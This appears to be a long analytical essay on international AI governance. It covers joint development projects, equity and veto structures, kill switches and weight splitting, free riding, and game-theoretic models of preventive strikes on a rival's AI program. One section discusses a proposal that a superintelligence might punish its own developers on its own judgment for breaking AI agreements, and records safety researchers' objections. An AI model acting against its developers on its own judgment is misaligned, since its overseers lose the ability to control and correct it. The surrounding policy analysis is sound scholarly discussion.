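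A former adviser to the French delegation recalled in the IAEA Bulletin that a 1947 Soviet counterproposal closely resembled the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets countries keep control of their nuclear industries but has inspectors check them. The other powers rejected the Soviet proposal. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* (2026), the UN dissolved its commission in 1952, and a much weaker agency began partial controls in 1957. The world ended up with inspection instead of joint ownership, and only after the main rivals had bombs. Proposals for AI now divide over whether to use inspection or joint ownership.

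### Building together or inspecting each other

Miles Brundage's "CERN for AI" (2024) would have countries and companies pool computing power, staff and security measures in one civilian project. It is named after the European physics laboratory whose members share the cost of machines none would buy alone. Miotti and Wasil had earlier proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium in *Taking control* (2023), along with a worldwide cap on the computing power anyone could use to train a model.

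The most detailed plan of this kind is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It models its "Intelsat for AGI" on the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Outside the project, members could not train a model with more than 10^27 operations without the project's approval. That limit is a thousand times the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which aims to prevent superintelligence for now.

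Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own developers, share the benefits of safe AI with other states, and use their control of chips to stop non-members from undercutting the rules. The proposal does not include a joint laboratory.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out Kokotajlo's Plan A, also leaves development to existing companies. The United States and China would open their research to each other and together raise a common limit on AI capability, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments would first track down the world's AI chips and move them into data centers that both could inspect. The planners expect to find 98.5% of the chips. They estimate that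 a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But open research would help such a project, because its developers could read everyone else's methods while hiding their own.

Under another proposal, multi-sovereign deterrence, an international organization would hold most frontier compute in a few secure facilities, and every member would also have its own means of monitoring and stopping dangerous work. A commentary from LawAI describes a joint American and Chinese laboratory called "OpenSeek", which would train one base model and adapt it into a separate version for each country.

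| Design | Who joins | What they share | Who controls the result | What members get | What happens to a non-member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Meant for all countries | Uranium and dangerous plants | An international authority | Peaceful atomic energy | No separate place for outsiders; violators face punishment |
| CERN for AI | Countries and companies | Compute, staff and security | The joint project | Use of shared resources | Depends on the version |
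| Chips for Peace | The United States and allies | Safety rules and export controls | Each government | Benefits of safe AI | May lose access to chips |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, then other buyers | Money, data centers and models | Votes weighted by equity | Profits, votes and advanced chips | Benefits if it does not race, otherwise no AI-related trade |
| Plan A | The United States and China, then others | Research and inspections | Each government, with the others watching | Access to AI and a share of the wealth | No licensed supply of chips |
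| Multi-sovereign deterrence | Any willing country | Most frontier compute | An international body, with national means of stopping work | Joint AI and a say in its limits | Loses access to joint compute; members may intervene |

A coalition of mid-sized countries could also start joint development without the United States or China. According to the *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), they could probably assemble enough compute to build frontier models in the next few years, but would need much more investment to keep up. Otherwise, it argues, they must choose between depending on American or Chinese AI and being weaker because they use less of it. In Europe 2031's forecast, Europe and the other countries besides the United States and China would together have about 16% of the world's compute in 2031. That is too little to contain an American holdout but could be enough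 to bargain with.

A lighter option is to postpone the choice. The United States would commit in advance to pause for one month once a panel of experts judged that an intelligence explosion was about to begin. During that month, it would hold a convention, open to any country that also paused, on how to govern what came next. With a lead of four to eight months over China, it could pause this long and still be ahead, though a month is very little time to negotiate a treaty.

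### Who would control a joint project

Forethought would give the United States 52% of the project's equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. It would sell 23% in stages and reserve the remaining 10% for all countries "in good standing", meaning those that neither train frontier models without permission nor attack members.

Votes are proportional to equity, so the United States, with 52%, could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could block any of these, since the other members don't have two thirds of the votes without it.

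The United States' position might be stronger than it looks from these numbers, because companies can buy equity but cannot vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, which is just over two thirds. It would then need only the agreement of five other founders, a condition that the draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves out.

Forethought accepts American predominance in order to get the United States to join, since the likely alternative is an American project with no foreign control. By joining, the United States would gain money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. The other founders could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, sell it to China or build a rival project. Forethought thinks all this is more likely if American leaders expect an intelligence explosion, because both the benefits of joining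 and the threats would then be larger. But it thinks they will more likely expect something closer to electricity or the internet.

Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership easier, although Taiwan could join later. Without Taiwan, the founders would not directly control the factories that make most advanced chips, so they would have to rely on commitments from a country they had excluded to accommodate its main adversary.

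The project would also have physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half the data centers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the model's weights and split them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them.

Splitting the weights would also make theft harder. Suppose each founder has an independent 5% chance of a serious leak each year. If all nine held complete copies, the chance of at least one leak would be 37%. If a thief needed six of the nine parts, the chance would be about one in a million. But a thief might instead attack the data centers, where the project must decrypt the model to run it. The kill switches would also be a risk if any founder could use one alone. If each had an independent 5% chance a year of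 doing so by mistake or for bargaining advantage, the chance of a needless shutdown would again be 37%.

### Free riders and the price of a settlement

Containment protects every member of the coalition, including those that contribute nothing. A member contributes voluntarily only if its own share of the benefit exceeds what it spends. Suppose ten equal members can each spend 1 unit on containment, and each unit reduces the coalition's expected losses by 5 units. The group gains from each contribution, but the contributor gets back only 0.5. A member that received 52% of the benefit would get back 2.6 and would contribute even if nobody else did, so a coalition with one very large member may be better funded than one of equals.

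Forethought's design reduces free riding by reserving some benefits for members, who receive profits in proportion to their investment and can buy advanced chips. Countries in good standing get a share of the profits without paying anything, as long as they don't race. Most of them could not have raced anyway, so fairness is a better reason for those payments than deterrence.

Satisfying the countries that could race would take much more equity. Half of the reserved 10% is split equally among countries and half is split by population. China has about 17% of the world's people, so it would get roughly 0.9% of the equity. To see how weak an incentive this is, suppose that equity in the project represented all future wealth, worth 1,000 in total, and that a country that lost the race would get 1. China's share would be about 9. This assumption exaggerates the problem, since China would keep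 its own economy and could trade in AI products.

| Offer to the outsider | Log utility: races if its chance exceeds | Risk-neutral: races if its chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (good standing only) | 32% | 1% |
| 23.9% (good standing plus all the equity for sale) | 79% | 24% |
| 50% | 90% | 50% |

Even a risk-averse state might reject the smallest offer if it thought it had a one in three chance of winning. China could buy more equity but would still be unable to outvote the United States. A security guarantee might matter more to a frightened state than further profits. Under Forethought's proposal, the project would promise countries in good standing not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. If the state that was offered 23.9% saw only an even chance of the project keeping its word, and expected to lose everything otherwise, its log-utility threshold for rejecting the offer would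 fall from 79% to 40%.

Members can also learn from the joint project and then leave, becoming holdouts themselves. Plan A is meant to make this pointless by keeping progress reversible. Kokotajlo worries that if the deal collapsed after several years, both countries would have far more chips than before and would race even faster. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the planners' solution, "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", under which China would build its new data centers in Canada and the United States would build its new ones in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centers, so China would destroy the chips first. The United States would destroy its chips in Mongolia for the same reason.

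*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that either side might trigger this destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China might gain from destroying both countries' chips if its economy depended on them less than America's did. A dangerous project also can't be detected the way radar detects a missile launch, since experts may disagree about whether a rival has begun one.

### Pressing a rival to cooperate

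Drexler's payoffs do not by themselves make cooperation safe. He gives each state 95 if both cooperate. If only one competes, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. He puts the result of mutual competition at ±100 with a question mark, which averages zero if it is an even gamble. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by competing whatever its rival does. It gets 100 instead of 95 if the rival cooperates, and zero instead of −100 if the rival competes. Drexler expects informed and rational states that have confidence in each other to cooperate, but for that to happen the payoffs have to change.

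Strong defense could change them. Let x be the chance that a bid for dominance fails against a state that cooperates but defends itself, and suppose that failure reverses the payoffs. The bid is then worth 100 − 200x on average. Once x is above 2.5%, cooperating is the better choice for a state that is certain its rival will do the same. A state that is not certain should cooperate if it puts the chance of its rival cooperating above

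(100 − 200x) / 95

| Chance that a bid for dominance fails | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 100% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 25% | 53% |
| 40% | 21% |
| 50% | 0% |

With better defenses, states therefore need less trust to cooperate. Even at 10%, though, a state needs more confidence in its rival than the United States and China seem to have in each other.

Drexler also blames the failure to cooperate on military and political institutions organized around winning. *Coercive Cooperation* recommends pressing a reluctant rival to accept an arrangement that would benefit both sides. The pressure would come partly from ordinary diplomacy and partly from the dangers of the race itself.

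He prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling. A country that says it will defend itself if attacked is giving a warning, which is easy to believe because it would obviously want to do so. A threat to launch nuclear weapons if someone attacks an ally is harder to believe because carrying it out might be disastrous. A coalition could warn a holdout that racing may destroy them both, which should cause less resentment than Baruch's promise of punishment.

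A warning works only on a state that accepts the facts behind it and dislikes the outcome. A risk-neutral holdout might agree about the danger and race anyway. Pressure can also look like an attempt at domination, especially if the side applying it has the better AI. Drexler replies that the other side should be free to apply the same pressure in return, and that both should avoid a visible confrontation. The Soviet reaction in 1946 suggests how hard it is to avoid suspicion, since Molotov saw Baruch's offer of peaceful atomic energy for everyone as a plan to keep the Soviet Union weak.

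### Asking the AI to punish defectors

A treaty is difficult to enforce against a holdout that wins, because the winner may be stronger than everyone else combined. *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) suggests that the winner's own AI could enforce it. Governments and companies would publicly agree that anyone who gains an advantage by breaking an AI agreement should lose more than they gained. A superintelligence trained on human writing would learn of this and, if it had roughly human values, might punish its makers for their treachery or refuse to reward them for it.

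Let r be the chance that the AI does this. If the holdout would be left with nothing, this risk deters it exactly as much as an equal chance of retaliation by the coalition, but Manheim's version would still work after the coalition had lost.

Deterrence also depends on the size of the penalty. If the AI takes k times the gain from a defector with probability r, a risk-neutral actor expects to lose by defecting only if k is greater than 1/r. At r = 25%, the penalty has to be more than four times the gain. Nobody can take that much from a winner who has gained nearly everything in the world, so the proposal seems better suited to deterring small violations than the largest one.

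A holdout could also try to lower r by training its AI to obey it and ignore other people's agreements. Manheim concedes that this is possible but argues that it would be foolish, since an AI that disregards commitments could betray its makers too. But an obedient AI might serve its owner faithfully and disregard everyone else, which is roughly what an ambitious ruler would want. Safety researchers may also object to an AI that punishes its developers on its own judgment, because its developers do not control it. A state that never signed the agreement could also deny that it had betrayed anybody.

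Manheim claims only that his proposal would shift incentives somewhat, and that seems right. The proposal needs no inspectors and costs almost nothing. Even a small r would discourage an actor that was nearly indifferent about racing.

### A coalition strong enough to dominate

The main objection to a joint project is that one powerful enough to contain any outsider may also be powerful enough to rule everyone. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that, if an intelligence explosion is fast and concentrated enough, the first project to build AGI could automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. The project's governing board would then effectively be a world government, whatever its founders had intended. Outsiders who saw this coming might steal the model, cut corners on safety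 to catch up, or bomb the project's data centers.

How far containment implies domination depends on the offense-defense balance. In a simple example, a coalition has four times the holdout's resources, and each side commits everything it has. The contest function p = mA/(mA + D) gives the attacker's chance of winning, where A and D are the attacker's and defender's resources. A higher m favors the attacker, and m is the same whichever side attacks.

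| Attack advantage (m) | Holdout attacks and wins | Coalition attacks and wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 2% | 29% |
| 1/3 | 8% | 57% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 43% | 92% |

If attack and defense are evenly matched, the coalition can limit the holdout to a 20% chance of conquering it only by having an 80% chance of conquering the holdout, so a peaceful outsider would be right to worry. If defense has a tenfold advantage, the coalition is far less threatening. It would not need more resources than the holdout, since two equal sides would each have only a 9% chance of conquering the other. Research that strengthens defense therefore makes the coalition both safer and less threatening to outsiders.

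Forethought's main reply is that sharing power among several governments prevents any one of them from becoming a dictatorship. It argues that each country will demand checks because it fears the others, and that few leaders of democracies want to be autocrats. Forethought also wants the arrangements to be temporary, so that countries can design permanent ones later with AI's help. Its draft treaty would require the permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But the strongest members may have gained so much power by then that nobody could make them renegotiate.

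Forethought prefers a group of democracies to a body that represents everyone. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. It adds that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a change of eight orders of magnitude, while going on to eight billion adds only about one or two more. This is a fair argument that a coalition of democracies would be much better than a dictator, but it would not reassure a government left out of the coalition. The founders' checks protect them from each other, and nine allies could still agree to disarm a country outside the group.

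An outsider would be safer if it had some power over the project. Multi-sovereign deterrence would give each participating country a way to stop dangerous work, which protects those that join. Plan A goes further by making China an equal partner. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said the deal should let other companies and countries catch up to the frontier, so that no president or chief executive controls a monopoly. Each country would regulate its own companies and the others would check, without a single global regulator.

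Joint development addresses the fear of a hegemon by giving up the coalition's lead. If everyone reaches the same level, the coalition can't use better AI to stop a holdout, so it has to rely on inspections, its larger stock of chips and a capability limit that everyone keeps to.

Plan A also gives little detail on how countries would settle disputes. In one scene, an American and a Chinese leader "bargain and threaten" over a new training method until they agree to ban it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that few governments would put their economies at a rival's mercy without clearer rules, and that China would object to any system in which it could lose a vote. One of the scenario's creators replied that open research and the countries' threat to each other's chips would still improve on the present, and invited better proposals.

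Smaller countries have more reason to worry. Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who would receive data centers, access to AI and a share of the wealth. A commenter on the critique argued that the governments and companies carrying out any such plan could always agree on a version that keeps more power for themselves. The monitoring would make this easier. Under Plan A, governments could inspect most of what people do with AI, and according to the critique, the plan has no strong mechanism to make them respect its privacy rules. The scenario's defenders answer that abuse would be harder than it is now, because more companies and countries would be at the frontier and the public could see how they train their models.

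### What governments were doing in late 2026

Governments were far from a joint AI project when the UN General Assembly opened in September 2026. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls on AI, describes that week. On September 21, Finland, Norway and 20 other countries jointly declared that humans must keep control of AI. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and the presidents of France and Finland asked for stronger controls. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On September 23 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face told the Security Council that they supported international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

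Trump's position rules out most of these designs for now, because the United States has most of the compute. The mid-sized countries could still begin among themselves. Aguirre urges every country to close its market to companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

China's position is less clear. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and warn the United States against provoking it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Chinese leaders not only want to avoid falling behind but also consider technological self-reliance essential to their regime's security, and so would be reluctant to depend on a joint project or on data centers in Canada. Tsinghua CISS, a research center in Beijing,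 notes that the two governments have at least announced that they will resume official talks on AI.

Plan A's creators put the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that much Chinese progress builds on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China too, even before any agreement between them.

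## Why the coalition would be tempted to strike first

If governments can't agree on a joint project and export controls keep losing their effect, the coalition may see its lead shrinking with no peaceful way to restore it. It could then attack the holdout's data centers, chip factories or power plants while it is still stronger. This would be a preventive strike, meant to stop a rival from growing stronger, rather than a preemptive strike, which answers an attack that the state believes is imminent. Writers on AI often call both "preemptive", but international law treats them very differently.

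### A promise the holdout could later break

Rational leaders should rarely fight, because war destroys wealth they could have divided instead. Fearon described this puzzle in a 1995 article and suggested that wars can still happen because states cannot always bind themselves to a bargain. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that a rising state would like to guarantee that it won't exploit its rival later, and the declining state would like to accept. Both know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state is dominant, so the declining state may fight while it still can.

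Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives the condition under which this happens. Suppose the holdout would win a war today with probability p, and a war in any later round with probability p + Δ. War destroys a fraction d of whatever the two sides are fighting over. After the shift, the holdout can demand a share of (p + Δ)(1 − d), because it could expect to get that much by fighting. If the coalition cares enough about the future, it does better to fight now when

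Δ(1 − d) > d

The left side is what the coalition gains by fighting before the shift instead of after it, and the right side is what the war costs. Δ is how much the holdout's chance of winning a war will improve once its new AI is ready. The cost d includes wrecked data centers and lost trade, and ruined cities if the war turns nuclear. The holdout's present strength, p, cancels out, so a weak actor that is about to become much stronger can be a more tempting target than a strong one whose strength isn't changing.

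In the contest function used earlier, with attack and defense evenly matched, a holdout with a quarter of the coalition's resources wins 20% of the time. If AI doubles the holdout's effective strength, its chance rises to 33%, and the coalition gains by fighting first only if war would destroy less than 12% of the total. If AI makes the holdout ten times as strong, its chance rises to 71%, and the coalition gains by fighting first even if war would destroy a third of the total. The coalition never gains by fighting first if war would destroy half or more, because Δ, the rise in the holdout's chance of winning, cannot exceed 1.

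The coalition fights because it expects to make painful concessions to the holdout once the holdout is stronger, even if the holdout never attacks or plans to.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Powell's general condition compares the change in power during one round of bargaining with what the two sides save by staying at peace. If war would destroy 10% of the total, the coalition fights over any shift of more than about 11 percentage points in a single round. A 40-point rise in one round would lead to war, but if the same rise came in eight rounds of five points each, the holdout could avert war each time by making concessions. A round is roughly the time the two sides need to reach a new deal, which takes governments months or years. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, they may not have that long.

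Concessions can also shift power. Fearon studied states that bargain over strategic territory, where each concession weakens a state's position in later bargaining. Powell recounts that these states never fight as long as each small concession shifts the balance of power only slightly. War becomes possible when one concession shifts the balance sharply, as surrendering a mountain pass might. Letting a holdout have slightly more compute each year would usually shift the balance gradually. But if the next batch of chips might be enough to start an intelligence explosion, the coalition could go to war over a request that looks modest.

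Better information about the holdout does not always reduce the temptation to strike. Powell cites Britain in the late 1930s, where leaders at first hoped that limited concessions would satisfy Hitler. As they learned more about his aims, they became surer that no concession they could accept would be enough. Similarly, a coalition could make a better offer if it learned that its holdout was merely frightened, but it would have a stronger reason to attack if it learned that the holdout was expansionist.

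The most direct remedy would be for the holdout to make a commitment that it couldn't break later. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI might help states make binding commitments. But the holdout would have to install the binding mechanism before becoming strong enough to remove it.

### Why cautious actors might attack

In Powell's inequality, payoffs are proportional to resources, which is how a risk-neutral actor would value them. The coalition's members, however, are risk-averse, and this can make them quicker to attack, because waiting is also risky.

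An illustration with invented numbers shows how. On the earlier scale, where total resources are 1,000, let peace be worth 500 to the coalition. A successful strike leaves it with 250, because the fighting and its aftermath cost half of what it had. Defeat leaves it with 0.01, whether it comes from a strike that goes disastrously wrong or from the holdout's breakout, the point at which the holdout gains a capability the coalition can no longer counter. Let b be the chance of breakout if the coalition waits and s the chance that a strike ends in disaster. The coalition strikes when

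(1 − s)·u(250) + s·u(0.01) > (1 − b)·u(500) + b·u(0.01)

If s, the chance that the strike goes wrong, is 5%, a coalition with logarithmic utility strikes once it puts the chance of breakout above about 11%, while a risk-neutral coalition would wait until that chance reached 52.5%. The thresholds differ because, under logarithmic utility, losing half of one's wealth is far less bad than losing nearly all of it. If the strike could not go wrong, the log-utility coalition would give up half its wealth to remove a 6.4% chance of ruin.

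If an actor strikes when it sees an 11% chance of a breakout, nearly nine out of ten strikes would hit a project that was never going to break out. The coalition could know this and still consider a strike worthwhile, which would frighten a state that only wants to be left alone.

A nuclear-armed holdout raises the chance of disaster and can make a failed strike worse than losing the race. In the right-hand half of the table, a victorious holdout would leave the coalition with 10, while nuclear war would still leave it with 0.01.

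| Chance that a strike ends in disaster | Log utility, breakout leaves 0.01 | Risk-neutral, breakout leaves 0.01 | Log utility, breakout leaves 10 | Risk-neutral, breakout leaves 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 52.5% | 31% | 54% |
| 15% | 20% | 57.5% | 57% | 59% |
| 30% | 34% | 65% | 95% | 66% |
| 50% | 53% | 75% | Never strikes | 77% |

The risk-averse coalition is always the side more willing to attack when breakout and a failed strike are equally ruinous. If nuclear war is worse than breakout, the coalition becomes the less willing side once the chance of disaster exceeds about 16%. A holdout could exploit this by convincing the coalition that defeat would be bearable, but that is another promise it could break after winning.

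Poor intelligence also weakens the case for a strike. Suppose the coalition knows about only some of the holdout's sites, so a strike has a 50% chance of missing the project that matters. With a 5% chance of disaster, the log-utility threshold rises from 11% to 20%. If a miss also doubles the chance of breakout by making the holdout race harder, a strike is never worthwhile, because the coalition spends half its wealth and the overall chance of breakout stays the same. The coalition may also have to strike more than once, and each attempt would carry its own risk of disaster.

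Powell describes another motive for war, the expense of permanent defense. A coalition that holds 80% of the world's resources and spends a fifth of them on containment keeps 64% for everything else. Suppose it has an 80% chance of winning a war, after which it would own whatever was left and need no more defenses. A risk-neutral coalition would then fight if the war destroyed less than a fifth of the world's resources. A log-utility coalition would refuse even if the war destroyed nothing, because a 20% chance of ruin is far worse to it than a permanent defense budget. Its temptation to strike therefore comes from fear of breakout, since the cost of containment would not be enough.

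### What governments did about rivals' nuclear programs

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons until 1949 and a large advantage for years afterward. Some Americans wanted to go to war before the Soviet Union caught up. In August 1950 the Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, gave a speech suggesting that the United States start a war to compel peace, and the White House disowned it. The next month the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College, Orvil Anderson, who had talked of bombing Soviet atomic sites. President Eisenhower privately wondered in 1953 whether duty to future generations might require choosing the moment for war, but his administration formally rejected the idea the following year.

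The planners' reasons fit Powell's inequality fairly well. NSC-68, the strategy paper that President Truman's advisers wrote in 1950, said that an atomic attack was unlikely to make Moscow surrender and that Soviet forces would probably be able to overrun most of Europe and Asia in response. The war would therefore have been very destructive and might not have prevented the shift in power. NSC-68 also said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, a consideration that is not in the inequality.

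China's program looked like an easier target. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study the next spring argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance enough to justify an attack, and in September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. China tested its first bomb a month later. American analysts had expected it to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so an attack based on their estimates might have hit the wrong plant. In 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites, and the US government discouraged such an attack.

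Neither case led to war between the two nuclear powers, which suggests that leaders can tolerate a dangerous rival's rise. But nuclear weapons let each side deter the other, so a rival's bomb did not leave the United States defenseless. If superintelligence could defeat every deterrent, the shift in power would be much larger than any that American leaders faced in 1950 or 1964. Two cases of restraint are also a small sample, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 could easily have ended differently.

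On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq never rebuilt it. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that Iraq had not had a determined weapons program before the attack. After the raid, Saddam Hussein secretly put many more people and much more money into enriching uranium. Inspectors discovered the scale of this work only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

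Defenders of the 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor reply that Iraq still had no bomb a decade later, and that Saddam might have wanted one anyway. Both points may be right, but the delay proved valuable partly because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost a war, which no planner in 1981 could have counted on. Syria better supports the case for strikes, since it did not visibly restart its program after Israel destroyed a suspected reactor there in 2007. But after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors could no longer verify where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was.

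Mistaken intelligence can also start a preventive war against a program that no longer exists. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, largely on the grounds that Iraq had or was rebuilding weapons of mass destruction, and found no active program. In a 2014 article, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued that large, fast shifts in power usually come from a state's own decision to arm. A rival that can detect this decision can deter it by threatening to attack, so the danger of war is greatest when the rival can't detect it.

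AI projects would be hard to set back by bombing alone. If quarterly chip sales grew 2.5-fold a year, as on the earlier trend, a holdout that lost nine tenths of its chips could return to its old total in about eight months by continuing to buy at the same pace. It would also still have its researchers and any hidden copies of its model weights. A strike would delay the holdout much longer if the coalition could stop it from replacing its chips, so control of chip supplies would remain important after fighting began.

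### Would states go to war over AI?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons to expect war. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Under those assumptions, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival, especially if it might cancel their nuclear deterrents. They might attack its data centers or chip factories before the project succeeded, using hackers, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the fighting stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

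They say a state could avoid this risk in only three situations. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, in which case there is no race. It might hide the project, though the data centers, energy use and supply chains would probably be too large to conceal. Or its rivals might think they could win the race themselves, which requires a contest so close that nobody has time for safety. Good security does not remove the risk either, because rivals who can't keep pace by stealing the model have more reason to attack the project.

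In this argument, the United States is the lone racer and the rest of the world considers striking, though a joint project could alarm outsiders in the same way. The argument depends on its first assumption, which Fearon's case that nuclear forces would survive puts in doubt.

Katzke and Futerman think that informed states would rather hold back together than race. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other does. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets nothing. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance of the other holding back is above one in nine. This threshold is low because the example values lone victory at only 2, and an expansionist would value it more highly.

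In the "rival AI deployment problem", a state has highly convincing evidence that its rival has a more than 75% chance of being able to deploy advanced AI within two years. It can accept this, negotiate an agreement on how the AI may be used, or threaten coercion, starting with sanctions and moving through sabotage to military strikes. Acceptance has precedents. The Soviet Union allowed itself to collapse without a major war, and Britain gave way peacefully to American leadership. The usual recommendation is to negotiate before deployment, as the least bad option, but the state would still need a reason to trust its rival's promise.

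The chance of breakout is also lower than the chance that the rival has the capability, because the rival might not use it. If the chance of capability is 75% and a capable rival has a one in five chance of using its AI to seize control, the chance of breakout is 15%. In the first example above, a log-utility coalition would then strike if striking carried a 5% risk of disaster, but not if it carried a 15% risk.

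Burdette and Demelash (2025) are less worried. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, they consider three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They find that a state seems more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This makes sense in Powell's terms, since a state that already had AGI might expect to win quickly and at little cost. The coalition could therefore become more dangerous to the holdout after pulling ahead, even though it would then have the least to fear.

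RAND later retitled the work *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists its four main variables: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, how much it would harm the attacker, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The first and third are Powell's Δ and d. A preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a lasting military advantage to whoever gets it first. They might then risk one if they also believed they could avoid a general war.

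Clark argues that briefing leaders on the importance of AGI could make war more likely, because leaders who do not take it seriously have little reason to attack anyone over it. Keeping them ignorant is not a good solution, since they would also neglect safety and might panic when they finally noticed. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, as many earlier technologies did, even leaders who understand it well should feel less pressure to attack.

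By 2026 the idea had reached Washington's think tanks. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, examines how AGI could shape competition between the United States and China. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Stokes thinks Washington should consider attacking Chinese data centers to keep China from reaching AGI. Stokes wants the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to start working out what intelligence would justify an attack, according to the South China Morning Post, as quoted by ludditus in *Look who wants to start another war!* He also calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

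A government can plan for a strike without committing to one, and asking in advance what evidence it would need could prevent a hasty decision. But Chinese officials can also read the reports that discuss such planning. Chinese models trail American ones by several months, so Stokes's scenario requires a surprise breakthrough, which would leave little time to check whether it was real.

Rendall and colleagues accept that states have often fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They doubt that states would do so over AI in present conditions. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers tend to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not destroy an AI program. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless.

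These doubts would weaken if leaders could see an intelligence explosion under way. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might do the same to avoid falling under a rival's control. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, could more easily turn into war if both sides were racing. The risk of a preventive strike therefore seems low in an ordinary year but could rise very quickly near a breakthrough. The coalition would then have to decide whether to strike when b and s would be hardest to judge.

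Miscalculation could add to the danger. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, so both sides might believe they would win. Rendall and colleagues also point out that one side might secretly have hacked the other's forces. The hacked side could then enter a confrontation without knowing how weak it had become.

### How the holdout would respond

A holdout that expects an attack has reason to hide and to hurry. If it needs 12 months to finish its AI and faces a 5% chance of being hit each month, it has a 54% chance of finishing without being hit. If it finishes in six months, or hides well enough to halve the monthly risk, that chance rises to about 74%.

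Rushing makes the holdout's project less safe, but the threat of attack can make it the better choice. Suppose careful development takes 12 months and has a 10% chance of a fatal accident, while rushed development takes six months and has a 25% chance. Without any threat, the careful project succeeds 90% of the time and the rushed one 75%, so a sensible holdout takes its time. With a 5% monthly risk of attack, the careful project succeeds 49% of the time and the rushed one 55%. The coalition has then given the holdout a reason to build a more dangerous AI. If the accident would kill people everywhere, the coalition has increased the risk it wanted to avoid.

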